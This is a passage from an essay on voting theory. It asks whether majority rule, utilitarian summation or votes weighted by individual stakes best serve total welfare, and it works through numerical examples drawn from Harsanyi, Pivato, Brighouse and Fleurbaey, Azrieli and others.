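In the 60 to 40 example, using square roots makes the proposal look slightly worse, because everyone starts at 0.70 and the losers fall below the winners. The supporters gain about 1.76 in total and the opponents lose about 2.48. Losses therefore exceed gains by a larger proportion than under the plain sum, where the supporters gain 3 and the opponents lose 4.

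Utilitarians and prioritarians disagree when the winners start out much worse off than the losers. Suppose the 60 supporters rise from 0.20 to 0.25 and the 40 opponents fall from 0.90 to 0.80. Total welfare still falls by 1, so a utilitarian keeps the status quo. A prioritarian who sums the square roots of welfare finds a gain of about 3.17 and a loss of about 2.17, and so adopts the proposal. Many people would side with the prioritarian here.

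The theorem of d'Aspremont and Gevers can't settle this disagreement because, as they acknowledge, indifference to distribution is built into their invariance condition, which prevents the planner from knowing who is worse off. But prioritarians need a zero point that isn't arbitrary. If we add 1 to every figure in the last example, the supporters rise from 1.20 to 1.25 and the opponents fall from 1.90 to 1.80. Everyone's gains, losses and relative positions are the same, but the status quo now has the larger total of square roots. The quality-adjusted life year may supply such a zero point, since it puts death at 0, but many other measures of utility do not.

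Utilitarians have a stronger reply based on Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose everyone could exchange a guaranteed utility of 0.50 for an even chance of 1.00 or 0.02. The gamble's expected utility is 0.51, so if people choose by expected utility, everyone prefers it. But the average square root of utility falls from about 0.71 to 0.57, so the prioritarian must forbid a gamble that everyone wants, which violates the Pareto principle.

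Amartya Sen found a gap in this reply. The utilities in Harsanyi's theorem come from people's preferences among gambles and need not measure well-being. If a person's utility is the square root of their well-being, adding utilities amounts to being prioritarian about well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk agree with Sen and conclude from the theorem that if it is right to be cautious in risking one's own well-being, it is right to give extra weight to people who have less of it. A utilitarian about well-being has to say that an even bet between doubling one's well-being and losing it all is as good as keeping what one has, which is hard to believe.

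Some prioritarians would rather give up the Pareto principle for risky prospects and keep it for certain outcomes. They can point to the lotteries with Ann and Bob, where the second lottery is sure to give the benefit to only one of them. Preferring the lottery that treats them alike isn't obviously perverse. The case for the plain sum is therefore strongest when the utility figures come from choices among gambles, because those figures already reflect people's caution about bad outcomes.

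### Can the sum override rights?

Suppose a town could close a small congregation's place of worship. The other 9,900 residents would each gain 0.01 in welfare from quieter streets, and the 100 members would each lose 0.50. The total gain is 99 and the total loss is 50, so the utilitarian rule seems to favour closing it. Rawls thought such reasoning violated Immanuel Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends in themselves and not merely as means to the social good.

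Harsanyi answered by applying the utilitarian test to general rules. Under rule utilitarianism, an act is right if it follows the rule that would produce the most welfare if everybody followed it. A rule that let officials close any congregation whenever the totals seemed favourable would worry many people besides these 100, and officials would sometimes get the totals wrong. Harsanyi argued that a society is better off with rights that people respect except in extreme emergencies. The philosopher R. M. Hare reached a similar position by separating two levels of moral thinking. He thought we should use careful utilitarian reasoning to choose our everyday principles, and then nearly always act on them. A well-brought-up person may find it impossible to break one of these principles even on the rare occasion when doing so would do more good, but Hare thought the principles were worth having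 despite that loss.

Utilitarians can also question the figures. Blackorby and colleagues include liberty and autonomy in their measure of well-being, so losing a freedom lowers welfare in itself, apart from its other effects.

These replies give utilitarians good reasons to respect rights in practice, but they don't fully answer Rawls's objection. In each reply, the congregation is safe because of the effects of protecting it, so different facts could remove that protection. Still, the objection gives no reason to prefer majority rule. If the other residents gained only 0.001 each, their total gain would be 9.9 and the utilitarian rule would protect the congregation, but it would still lose a vote by 9,900 to 100.

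### Malice and habit

Part of the satisfaction people get from a policy may come at other people's expense. Suppose each of the 60 supporters gained 0.03 from better services and 0.04 from seeing the other side humiliated, or 0.07 in all. The total gain would be 4.2 and the total loss 4, so the proposal would pass. Without the supporters' spite, the gain would be only 1.8 and the proposal would fail.

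Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, notes that the economic concept of utility doesn't exclude such preferences. People may want more equality, but they may also want discrimination against a particular group. He quotes the economist Marc Fleurbaey, who describes the usual remedy as counting only self-centred preferences, so that the distribution of resources doesn't depend on who loves or hates whom. This removes the 0.04, but also people's concern for strangers. Manski thinks economists should consider the wider preferences people actually have.

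A utilitarian could discount malice and keep kindness. Most people would want this, but someone would have to decide which satisfactions count. The Pareto principle would also have to concern what is good for people instead of what they prefer, because if everyone in a group enjoyed watching the others suffer, a policy might satisfy all their preferences and be good for none of them. Harsanyi's theorem still holds if we change its premises in the same way, as Gustafsson and Kowalczyk do. Majority rule has an advantage here, because it gives the most hateful person only one vote, while a sum that includes malicious satisfactions gives that person more influence than anyone else.

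Habit can also distort preferences, especially when one option is the status quo. People who have lived with little for a long time may have stopped wanting more, so their stated preferences understate what they would gain. Others may dread a change they would soon get used to. Blackorby and colleagues avoid relying on such preferences by defining utility as how good a person's whole life is from that person's own point of view. They note that people's actual preferences may differ from this because of irrationality, altruism or lack of information. If opponents' discomfort with the proposal would fade within a year, this measure counts at most one year of discomfort in a life of perhaps eighty.

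## The case that majority votes usually pick the better policy

Applying the utilitarian rule requires figures that few groups will ever have. A group can do without them by voting if majorities nearly always choose the policy with the higher total welfare, as some writers think they do. The legal scholar John Hart Ely, whom Manski quotes, wrote in 1977 that democracy is "a sort of applied utilitarianism", partly because he expected people with little at stake not to vote. Other writers make a similar claim about votes in which everyone takes part. Their argument depends on how a policy's gains and losses are spread across the population.

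### The break-even vote share

Let g be the average gain of the people who support the proposal, l the average loss of those who oppose it, and p the vote share. Adopting B changes average welfare by

p·g − (1 − p)·l

This is positive when p·g is larger than (1 − p)·l. Adding p·l to both sides gives p·(g + l) > l, so the proposal raises welfare when

p > l / (g + l)

The right-hand side is the break-even vote share. If g and l are equal, it is one half, and majority rule and the utilitarian rule always agree. In the 60 to 40 example, g is 0.05 and l is 0.10, so the proposal needed more than two thirds of the vote to raise welfare, but it got only 60%. For the useful proposal that lost by the same margin, the break-even share is one third, so its 40% was enough to raise welfare but not to win.

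Only the ratio of l to g matters:

| Average loss ÷ average gain | Break-even vote share |
|---|---|
| ½ | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 1½ | 60% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |

A majority makes a mistake only when the vote share falls between one half and the break-even share, at which total gains equal total losses. If 80% of voters support a proposal, its opponents must lose more than four times as much on average as its supporters gain before the result lowers welfare. If 51% support it, an average loss 1.05 times the average gain is enough. Defenders of majority rule as a guide to welfare can therefore try to show either that the two sides usually have about the same amount at stake, or that when they don't, the vote is usually lopsided enough for the difference not to matter.

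### When everyone has the same amount at stake

In 1969 the political scientist Douglas Rae asked which voting rule people should want before they know what their group will be voting on. They can't tell which side they will be on, so Rae judged each rule by the probability that its result would match a person's preference. Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025), in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty*, call this probability the person's responsiveness. Rae found that majority rule does best by this standard, and Taylor (1969), in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*, proved that no other rule does as well.

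The Rae–Taylor theorem holds because majority rule always picks the policy with more votes. The people who get their way are the ones who voted for the chosen policy, so majority rule satisfies as many people as possible in every vote. It therefore also does so on average, however likely each set of ballots is.

For example, suppose nine people vote and each is equally likely to be for or against a proposal, independently of the others. Under majority rule, each gets their way about 64% of the time. If the group requires six votes for a change, the result differs only when exactly five people are in favour. Four people then get their way instead of five, so each person's chance of getting their way drops to about 61%.

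Getting one's way more often is the same as being better off only if every win is worth the same amount. Nakada and colleagues give the simplest case, in which a person's utility is 1 when the group makes the choice they prefer and 0 when it doesn't. With equal stakes, the break-even share is one half, so majority rule unsurprisingly maximizes welfare. The theorem's main contribution is to show that only the stakes have to be equal. Some people may be much more likely than others to support changes, and votes may be correlated.

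Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, describe how several researchers generalized the result in 1972. These later versions still require gains and losses to be the same size. Rae used the term "positional preferences" for cases where they differ, such as when opponents of a change lose more than supporters gain. Any supermajority requirement can then be the best rule, depending on how much larger the losses are. For instance, if supporters always gained 0.05 and opponents always lost 0.10, a group seeking to maximize welfare would require a two-thirds vote for every proposal.

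Nakada and colleagues extend the theorem to groups that have no idea how likely each combination of votes is. They look for rules under which, whatever the probabilities, at least one person gets their way more than half the time. If a rule fails this test, reversing all its decisions would be at least as good for everyone. In a group with an odd number of members, majority rule is the only rule that passes and treats all voters alike. The two-thirds rule fails with nine voters if every proposal has exactly five supporters, a different five each time. The rule then blocks every proposal, and each person gets their way only four times in nine. Reversing every decision would raise that to five times in nine.

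### When the stakes are equal only on average

In any real vote, some people care more than others. Majority rule can handle this if how much voters have at stake is unrelated to which side they are on. *The Distortion of Binomial Voting Defies Expectation* (Gonczarowski, Kehne and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem about this case, assuming that every voter's utility for each option is drawn independently from the same probability distribution.

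1. Call the expected value of the larger of two draws μ₂ and that of the smaller μ₁. Each voter prefers the option with the larger draw.
2. If k of the n voters prefer B, the expected total utility of B is k·μ₂ + (n − k)·μ₁, and that of A is (n − k)·μ₂ + k·μ₁.
3. The difference is (2k − n)·(μ₂ − μ₁). This is positive exactly when k is more than half of n.

So majority rule gives the highest expected welfare for every possible distribution, and nobody needs to know which one applies. For instance, if utilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, μ₂ is two thirds and μ₁ is one third. After a 60 to 40 vote, the winner's expected average utility is 0.53 and the loser's is 0.47. Supporters' expected gain and opponents' expected loss are both μ₂ − μ₁, so the break-even share is again one half.

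However, in a large group with these evenly spread utilities, majority rule picks the worse policy in about one vote in five, even though no other use of the same ballots would do better. The margin of votes and the difference in total welfare both follow bell curves, with a correlation of about 0.82, and two such quantities have the same sign about 80% of the time. The mistakes tend to happen when the policies are nearly equal in total welfare, so they reduce welfare less than their number suggests. Majority rule achieves about 82% of the improvement over a coin toss that a perfectly informed planner would.

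Most of the other research on average welfare compares rules for three or more options. *Optimal Voting* (Armstrong and Mattei, 2026) reviews this work. Weber showed that the Borda count gives the highest expected welfare in large groups when utilities are independent and evenly spread. Bordley (1983) and Merrill (1984) used computer simulations to study other distributions and voting rules. More recent experiments place voters and options in space and assume that voters prefer nearby options. The Borda count typically gives much higher welfare than other rules in these experiments too.

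Armstrong and Mattei study a range of welfare measures, from prioritarian ones, which give extra weight to the worst-off people, to ones that favour the best-off. They prove that, for nearly all these measures, the best rule in a large group awards points according to each voter's ranking. With only two options, every sensible rule of this kind is majority rule. Majority rule therefore does as well as any rule can in their model, even by prioritarian standards.

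But these results depend on treating the two policies as interchangeable before anyone votes. Armstrong and Mattei assume that relabelling the options doesn't change the probabilities. They note that, with many voters, every option then has nearly the same expected welfare, so the choice of voting rule makes little difference to the average person. A status quo and a proposal aren't interchangeable, since somebody designed the proposal to change things for particular people.

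Correlation between voters' interests can also weaken the case for majority rule, but Schmitz and Tröger find that it remains the best rule when those interests tend to move together, so that one person's large gain makes gains for others more likely. In their example, a military threat would make everyone keener on defence spending. They compare majority rule with all rules that treat voters alike and never reward a dishonest vote. They assume that each person is equally likely to prefer either policy, with the same possible intensities.

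Majority rule can fail in their model when minorities tend to care more. In a simplified version of one of their examples, three voters choose between policies A and B, one of which is a niche policy. A and B are equally likely to be the niche policy. Each voter has a 10% chance of gaining 3 units from it and a 90% chance of losing 1. If exactly one voter prefers B, there is a 90% chance that B is the niche policy, in which case choosing B over A raises total welfare by 1, and a 10% chance that A is, in which case choosing B lowers total welfare by 5. On average, choosing B raises total welfare by 0.4, although two of the three voters oppose it. The group would do better than majority rule by tossing a coin whenever the vote isn't unanimous.

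### Pivato's argument from large populations

The economist Marcus Pivato goes further, arguing in *Statistical utilitarianism* (2013) that in a large population, majority rule will usually choose the policy with the higher actual welfare, not just the higher expected welfare. He starts from the fact that the two rules agree whenever the median and mean change in utility have the same sign. Pivato calls such a population "reasonable", while Manski calls it "concordant".

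One way to guarantee this is for the mean change to be more than one standard deviation (a measure of how widely the changes are spread) above or below zero. The median of any distribution is at most one standard deviation from the mean, so it must then be on the same side of zero as the mean.

This guarantee holds however skewed the distribution is, but it seldom applies to a close contest. If everyone has the same amount at stake, the mean change exceeds one standard deviation only when at least about 85% of people are on the same side. If the changes follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the threshold is about 84%. In the 60 to 40 example, the standard deviation is about 0.07 and the mean is only −0.01, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

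Pivato's other results cover closer votes by making assumptions about where people's utilities come from. He supposes that each person's utilities are an independent draw from some underlying distribution in which, for every pair of options, the mean and median differences have the same sign. A normal distribution satisfies this condition as long as no two options have the same mean, because its mean and median are equal. In a large population, the actual mean and median will probably be close to those of the distribution, so they will probably have the same sign too. For n voters and m options, he shows that when n is large enough, the chance that the two rules disagree about any pair of options is at most

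(m²/2) · (3√n · qⁿ + C/n)

The term with q limits the chance that the median has the wrong sign, and the term with C does the same for the mean. Pivato gives an example with 10,000 voters and seven options. With q = 0.98 and C = 10, the first term is negligible and the second gives a risk of about 2.5%, so the option that beats all the others in majority votes also has the highest welfare with a probability of at least 97.5%. With only two options, there is one pair to compare, and the same reasoning gives a probability of at least 99.9%.

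Pivato assumed these values of q and C for illustration rather than estimating them from data. Both are substantial assumptions. A q of 0.98 means that, in the underlying distribution, at least 60% of people are on the same side in every comparison. A C of 10 means that the mean difference between any two options is at least about a third of a standard deviation. If that minimum were only a twentieth, C would be 400, and the bound on the risk of disagreement with two options would be 4%. The formula is also uninformative for small groups. With 100 voters and q = 0.98, it gives a bound above 1, which places no limit on a probability.

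More importantly, a large population makes the two rules agree only if they already agree in the underlying distribution. Suppose 10,000 people are drawn from a distribution in which 60% gain 0.05 from the proposed policy and 40% lose 0.10. The vote share will almost certainly be close to 60% and the mean change close to −0.01, so the majority will almost certainly choose the worse policy, and a larger population would make this even more likely.

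Pivato also considers spatial models, which are common in political science. In these models, each voter has an ideal policy and is worse off the further the actual policy is from it. If the population is large and ideal policies are spread symmetrically around a centre, the option nearer the centre will very probably both win the vote and produce more total welfare.

Suppose a town spends 3 million dollars a year on parks and is considering spending 6 million. Each resident's loss is the square of the distance, in millions, between actual spending and their ideal amount. A resident whose ideal amount is x million gains 6x − 27 from the increase, so anyone who wants more than 4.5 million votes for it. If the residents' ideal amounts are spread symmetrically around 5 million, most of them support the increase and the average gain is 3.

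But the average ideal amount can be 5 million even if the ideal amounts aren't distributed symmetrically. Suppose 60% of residents want to spend 4 million and 40% want to spend 6.5 million. The mean gain is still 3, because it depends only on that average, but the increase loses the vote by 60 to 40. Each opponent would lose 3 and each supporter would gain 12. The spatial model therefore depends on symmetry as much as the simpler one does.

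### Policies that fall heavily on a few people

Many disputed policies aren't symmetrical. Suppose a city of 1,000 people chooses a site for a waste plant. The plant makes 950 residents better off by 0.01 each through lower charges, while the 50 who live nearby lose 0.30 each. The total gain is 9.5 and the total loss is 15. The break-even vote share is 0.30/0.31, or about 97%, so even a 95% majority is too small for the plant to increase total welfare.

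Benefits can be concentrated in the same way. In *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang discuss a proposal to allow taller buildings in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which would provide more affordable housing. They imagine that 10% of residents are renters at risk of losing their homes, who would each gain 100 units, and that the other 90% are homeowners, who would each lose 1 unit because property values would fall. The proposal loses by 90% to 10%, although its benefits are more than eleven times its costs. Benefits would have matched costs even if only about 1% of residents had been renters. The numbers are illustrative, but the paper points to similar real cases, such as wheelchair ramps or public transport for people who can't afford a car.

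A majority can favor the policy with the greater total welfare even when the gains and losses are skewed. In almost every country the mean income is above the median, because a few people earn a great deal. If a government took a tenth of everyone's income and shared the money out equally, most people would gain, while a small number would each lose a lot. The total gains and losses in money would be equal, but the changes in utility need not be skewed in the same way, because an extra dollar may matter more to poorer people. If it does, and if the tax doesn't discourage too much work, total welfare rises and the majority is right to support the policy.

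Pivato doesn't claim to have evidence that real gains and losses are symmetrical enough for his argument. He thinks that questions about how utility is distributed, and whether the distribution is the same from one decision to the next, "must be answered empirically". This is hard because researchers can observe how much money, time or health a policy gives or takes away, but they still have to decide how much these changes matter to different people.

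The theoretical case for symmetry is stronger when a policy consists of many small measures. A party's programme might change taxes, schools, bus routes and hospital waiting times, and each person's overall change is the sum of these effects. Sums of many small, unrelated effects tend to follow a symmetric bell curve even if the individual effects don't. The argument weakens if the same people lose from most of the measures, and it doesn't apply when a single effect dominates, as for someone whose home is in the path of a planned road. So Pivato's assumption is easier to accept for a choice between two broad programmes than for a referendum on one project.

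In *Condorcet meets Bentham*, Pivato (2015) again argued that the condition holds with very high probability under "certain plausible random processes". Manski objects to the paper's description of concordance as "a mild assumption". He argues that without restrictions on people's utilities, we cannot learn from the result of a vote whether the majority's choice is also the better one.

In Manski's example, everyone's utility under the status quo is between 0 and 1, and the proposal would move each person to either 0 or 1. People vote for it if they would end up at 1, so a 60% vote share means that average utility under the proposal is 0.60. With that same vote share, the majority is right to adopt the proposal if average utility is currently 0.50 but wrong if it is currently 0.70.

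Manski is right that Pivato's theorems rely on restrictions that a vote can't confirm, but this doesn't show that majorities are often wrong. Concordance requires much less than symmetry. If 70% of people support a proposal, it raises total welfare even if its opponents lose, on average, twice as much as its supporters gain. Concordance is a fairly mild assumption for a proposal that affects most people to a similar degree and wins comfortably, but a strong one for a close vote or for any policy designed to benefit or burden a small group.

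### How bad a majority's choice can be

Computer scientists use a measure called distortion to study how much welfare a group could lose, at worst, by following the majority. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) traces the measure to a 2006 paper by Procaccia and Rosenschein. Distortion is the welfare of the best option divided by the welfare of the option that a voting rule picks, in the least favourable case consistent with the votes. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always picks the best option.

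Researchers often assume that each person's utilities add up to 1, which amounts to rescaling them. With two options, this limits the distortion of majority rule to 3:

1. If each person's utilities for A and B add up to 1, so do the average utilities of A and B.
2. Everyone who votes for the winner has a utility of at least ½ for it, since it is the option they prefer. At least half the people vote for it. Even if everyone else has a utility of 0 for it, its average is at least ½ × ½ = ¼.
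3. The other option's average is therefore at most ¾, which is three times as much.

Anshelevich and colleagues give an example that comes as close to this limit as we like. Half the voters are almost indifferent, with a utility of about ½ for each option, and narrowly prefer the first. The other half have a utility of 0 for the first option and 1 for the second. If the tie goes to the first option, the average utility is about ¼, while the second option would have given about ¾.

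A bigger majority gives a better guarantee. If the winner has a share p of the vote, its average utility is at least p/2, so the ratio is at most (2 − p)/p. This limit is about 2.3 for a 60% majority and 1.2 for a 90% majority. Chance can also help when the vote is close. If the group tosses a coin after an even split, expected utility is ½ and the better option has at most ¾, so the ratio is at most 3/2. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) proves that no rule, even one that uses chance, can guarantee a ratio below 3/2 over all possible votes.

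The number 3 also appears in models that measure how bad a policy is for each person by its distance from them. Let D be the distance between the two policies, and pair each person who voted against the winner with someone who voted for it. The opponent can be at most D further from the winner than from the loser. The supporter is no further from the winner than from the loser, and must be at least D/2 from the loser. The pair's combined distance from the loser is therefore at least D/2, and their combined distance from the winner exceeds it by at most D, so it is at most three times as large. Any supporters left over are no further from the winner than from the loser, so the same limit holds for all voters together.

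The ratio can be lower if the policies aren't chosen to produce the worst case. Anshelevich and colleagues report that when two candidates are picked at random from among the voters, the distortion of majority rule is between 1.5 and 2 in general, and about 1.7 when everyone can be placed on a line from left to right. But the guarantees get much worse with more options. According to *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025), when each voter's utilities add up to 1, the lowest distortion that any rule can guarantee without using chance grows with the square of the number of options.

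None of these limits applies if utilities can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Suppose 51 people have a utility of 0 under A and 0.01 under B, while 49 people have 1 under A and 0 under B. The proposal wins, and average utility drops from 0.49 to about 0.005, about a 96th of its previous level. The drop can be by any factor, because the supporters' gain can be as small as we like. Flanigan and colleagues note that this can happen even with two voters. Requiring each person's utilities under A and B to add up to 1 excludes the example, because nobody can then be close to 0 under both policies.

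An unlimited ratio exaggerates how bad a majority's mistake can be, because the ratio depends on where the scale puts zero. If we add 1 to everyone's utility under both policies, the averages become 1.49 and about 1.005, and the ratio falls below 1.5. The utilitarian rule depends only on differences in welfare, which do have a limit. On a scale from 0 to 1, no one on the losing side can miss out on more than 1, so the average loss from a majority's mistake must be less than the losing side's share of the vote. A 51% majority could lower average welfare by almost 0.49. A 95% majority can't lower it by as much as 0.05, although it can take nearly everything from the other 5%.

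## The case for giving more weight to those with more at stake

A group could keep voting but give more votes to the people with the most to gain or lose. The philosopher Harry Brighouse and the economist Marc Fleurbaey propose this as a general principle in *Democracy and Proportionality*: "Power in any decision-making process should be proportional to individual stakes." A person's stake is how much the decision affects their interests. Brighouse and Fleurbaey count everything that makes a life go well as part of a person's interests, and they give nobody extra votes merely for feeling strongly. In a choice between A and B, a person's stake is the absolute difference between their utility under A and their utility under B.

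### Why the weighted vote matches the sum

Suppose each person gets votes in proportion to their stake and casts them all for the policy that is better for them. The policy with more votes then always has the greater total utility. The proof takes one line:

votes for B − votes for A = total gains − total losses = Σu(B) − Σu(A)

In the 60 to 40 example, if people get one vote for every 0.01 they have at stake, each supporter has 5 votes and each opponent has 10. The proposal loses 300 to 400, as the utilitarian rule requires. If everyone had the same stake, they would all have the same number of votes, as under ordinary majority rule.

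Weighted votes could also replace the bargain between the farmers and the commuters. Both proposals would have failed under weighted voting without a deal, because each loser had five times as much at stake as each winner and there were only two winners for every loser.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey state their theorem in a form that can favour the worse off. They apply a prioritarian function f, such as the square root, to each person's utility and set that person's weight at |f(u(B)) − f(u(A))|. By the same proof, the winning option has the greater total of f(u). In the earlier case where the 60 supporters start out much worse off than the 40 opponents, the proposal again loses 300 to 400 with plain weights. With square roots, each supporter's weight is about 0.053 and each opponent's about 0.054, so the votes count almost equally and the proposal wins.

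*Democracy and the Common Good* (Berndt Rasmussen 2013) defends the weighted rule at book length and relaxes the assumption that everyone votes in their own interest. People who vote for the common good do no harm if they judge it correctly. If ten of the 60 supporters opposed the proposal because it would lower total welfare, the weighted count would move from 300 for and 400 against to 250 for and 450 against.

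Mistakes are more worrying, because the proposal would win by 360 to 340 if just six of the 40 opponents wrongly expected to gain. Mistakes do less damage when both sides make them equally often. If 40% of the people on each side voted against their own interests, the proposal would still fail, by 360 to 340. Berndt Rasmussen argues that in large groups, under certain conditions, the weighted rule is nearly certain to pick the better policy even if voters judge only somewhat better than chance. A campaign that misled only the people with the most votes would be much more dangerous than mistakes spread evenly across both sides.

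### Respect, autonomy and good results

The theorem is one of three reasons Brighouse and Fleurbaey give for their principle. Another is equal respect, which is also the main argument for equal votes. They think that argument assumes people have roughly equal stakes, as they may in a national election. When stakes are very unequal, equal votes put some people under the control of others who hardly care about the result. They reply to Christiano's argument for equal votes that such votes let small interests override large ones.

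Brighouse and Fleurbaey's scheme differs from John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes for their greater competence. They argue that knowing more does not give anyone the right to represent other people's interests.

The remaining argument is based on autonomy. People have more control over their lives when they decide alone on matters that concern only them. By extension, when a decision concerns several people, those with more at stake should have more say. A country that held a national vote on every village's affairs would treat all its citizens alike but leave villagers with little control over their own lives.

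Respect and autonomy support giving more votes to people with higher stakes, but only the theorem explains why votes should be exactly proportional to stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey regard the principle as a general guide and don't insist on exact proportionality.

They also claim that the principle explains individual rights. Nobody else has a stake in what a person thinks, so that person should have the only vote on it. But other people often have a stake in how someone exercises a right. In the town that might close a congregation's place of worship, the other residents would gain more in total than the members would lose, so a weighted vote would close it.

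Berndt Rasmussen considers a similar problem, adapted from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which a woman is deciding whether to marry a suitor. If he had more at stake than she did, he could outvote her and marry her against her will. Berndt Rasmussen suggests ignoring a person's stake when their vote would threaten someone else's autonomy. This exception is sensible, but the woman's protection then comes from a separate judgement about autonomy, not from proportionality.

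### The price of equal votes

Azrieli (2015), in *The Price of “One Person, One Vote”*, measures how much welfare a group gives up by counting everyone's vote equally. He imagines a planner who must choose a voting rule before knowing what people prefer. The planner knows how likely each person is to favour each option and how much they would have at stake on average. Let W* be the expected welfare under the best possible voting rule, and W** the expected welfare under the best rule that gives everyone an equal vote. The price is

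1 − W**/W*

Welfare here means the winners' stakes minus the losers' stakes, so a coin toss has an expected welfare of zero. Suppose three voters are each equally likely to favour either option, and their stakes always add up to 12:

| Stakes of the three voters | Best rule (W*) | Equal votes (W**) | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 6 | 6 | 0% |
| 8, 2, 2 | 8 | 6 | 25% |
| 10, 1, 1 | 10 | 6 | 40% |

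Equal votes give the same expected welfare in every row because it depends only on the total of the stakes. The best rule does better as the stakes become more unequal, since it can let the first voter decide. Azrieli proves that making stakes more unequal never reduces the loss from using equal votes if everyone has the same probability of favouring the policy and each person's average stake is the same whichever option they favour. The loss is greatest when each person is equally likely to favour either option. It is smaller when landslides are likely, because equal and weighted votes then usually produce the same winner.

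In the most extreme case, all but one of 10,000 voters are nearly indifferent, and the welfare loss from equal votes is about 99%. That figure depends on scoring a coin toss as zero. If we instead counted each winner's stake and gave losers nothing, a coin toss would achieve half the total, so equal votes could never lose more than half.

The general pattern also has exceptions. When people differ in how likely they are to favour an option, making their stakes more equal can sometimes increase the welfare lost by weighting votes equally. The best weights in Azrieli's model depend only on average stakes, so nobody has to measure what each person stands to gain or lose in a particular vote. He gives the example of an academic department deciding whether to hire someone, where colleagues in the candidate's own field usually have more at stake. If stakes vary from vote to vote but nobody can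 predict whose will be high, equal votes produce as much welfare in this model as the best weights would.

A rule can sometimes treat everyone alike and still give more influence to people with more at stake. Azrieli, Jain and Kim (2025), in *Anonymous voting in a heterogeneous society*, describe two voters who are each almost equally likely to gain 10 or lose 100 from a reform, and a third who will almost certainly gain or lose 1. The best rule with equal votes requires unanimity, because a lone dissenter might well be losing 100, and it yields an expected welfare of about 2.6. A rule that also adopts the reform when the reported values are 10, 10 and −1 raises this to about 5. With extra provisions for unlikely combinations of reports, nobody expects to gain by lying. But this requires everyone to know the probabilities, and the advantage disappears if honesty must be each voter's best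 choice whatever the others do.

### If the stakes are known, why vote?

To give each opponent exactly twice as many votes as each supporter, an official must know that the opponents would lose 0.10 and the supporters would gain 0.05. An official who knows this can add up the gains and losses without holding a vote.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that a person's stake is how much the choice affects them, whichever policy they prefer. The official needs to know each person's stake, and the ballots then reveal their preferences. For example, the official may know that a tram line will make a big difference to the people who live beside it without knowing whether they will welcome the quicker journeys or dread the noise.

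This reply fails when the official can tell the size of the stake only by knowing its direction. For example, we know that a family in the path of a planned road has a lot at stake because it would lose its home. The reply also needs qualifying if the weights favour the worse off. With square roots, a person now at 0.50 has a weight of about 0.067 if the proposal would raise them to 0.60, but 0.075 if it would lower them to 0.40. An official who knows only the present level and the size of the change therefore can't calculate the exact weight.

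Rough weights need less information than exact ones and can still produce the right result. In the 60 to 40 example, it is enough to give each opponent more than one and a half times as many votes as a supporter. In the Cambridge housing example, each renter has 100 times as much at stake as a homeowner, but the taller buildings win as long as each renter gets more than nine times as many votes.

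Flanigan and colleagues prove that if officials overestimate people's stakes by different factors, none greater than δ, the worst-case ratio of the best option's welfare to the chosen option's grows by at most a factor of δ. With two options and exact weights, the better policy always wins. If officials overestimate no one's stakes by more than a factor of 2, the rejected policy can therefore have at most twice the welfare of the chosen one, a limit that equal votes do not guarantee.

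But voting with rough weights can still fail to choose the option with greater total welfare. In the waste plant example, each of the 50 neighbours has 30 times as much at stake as each of the other 950 residents. If each neighbour had ten votes and everyone else had one, the plant would still win by 950 votes to 500, although it lowers total welfare. Each neighbour would need more than 19 votes to block it. If only the neighbours could vote, they would reject the plant, but they would also reject it if everyone else's gain doubled, even though it would then raise total welfare.

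Rules based on residence give each person either a full vote or none. In 2006, the City of Stockholm held an advisory referendum on a congestion tax, and about 53% voted in favour. People in the surrounding municipalities complained that the tax would affect them too, and 14 of the municipalities held their own referendums. Berndt Rasmussen reports that adding these votes to the city's would have produced a majority of about 52.5% against the tax. But merging the electorates would give a commuter who drives in every day the same vote as a suburban resident who never enters the city. The weighted rule would give residents and commuters votes according to how much the tax affected them.

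Organizations can weight their members' votes more finely when there is something easy to count. Shareholders usually have one vote per share, and when Berndt Rasmussen was writing, Germany had 29 votes in the EU's Council of Ministers and Malta had three. These cases show that people sometimes accept unequal votes, but setting the weights is much easier here than for a choice about roads or housing, because nobody has to estimate how shares or populations translate into individual welfare.

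### Who decides what counts as a stake

If officials assign the weights, they gain much of the power that critics of the utilitarian rule fear. A group could instead vote on how to measure stakes, but it would first have to decide how much weight each member should have in that vote. Berndt Rasmussen acknowledges this regress and answers that people can dispute any distribution of votes, including an equal one. In Stockholm, people disagreed about who should have a vote.

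That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks equal votes are neutral, but weighted voting creates many more disputes. People can already argue about who belongs in the electorate when votes are equal, and weighting lets them also argue about every member's weight on every proposal. People also have historical reason to be suspicious of weighted votes, because in ancient Rome richer citizens' votes counted for more, partly on the reasoning that the rich had more to lose.

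In *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) agree that people's votes should depend on how much a decision affects them. They argue that this wouldn't let the rich dominate, because having more money at stake doesn't mean having a stronger interest. A small community that might lose a site important to its way of life could have more at stake than a billionaire with an investment to protect. They concede that some rich people would still have more influence than some poor people.

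Angell and Huseby disagree with Brighouse and Fleurbaey mainly about how to measure stakes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey want to use a theory of social justice, and Angell and Huseby object that citizens disagree about justice. Whoever builds one theory into the weights settles part of that disagreement before anyone votes. This is a strong objection, but it also applies to Angell and Huseby's own view, which requires someone to make contested judgements too. They would exclude offensive interests, such as an interest in harming others, and give more importance to the autonomy of people who have little of it.

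Angell and Huseby also warn that extra votes may not help the worse off. Disadvantaged voters might support a candidate whose policies make them poorer. They would then get even more votes at the next election and might use them to re-elect the candidate. Equal votes can't prevent such mistakes either, but they don't give people more power as their mistakes harm them.

They also argue, less convincingly, that someone slightly worse off than justice requires could have a larger stake than someone whose whole life depends on the decision. The theorem doesn't imply this, because a person's weight depends on how much the decision changes their position. If the weight is the difference between the square roots of the two positions, a person who rises from 0.20 to 0.21 has a weight of about 0.01, while one who falls from 0.90 to 0.60 has a weight of about 0.17.

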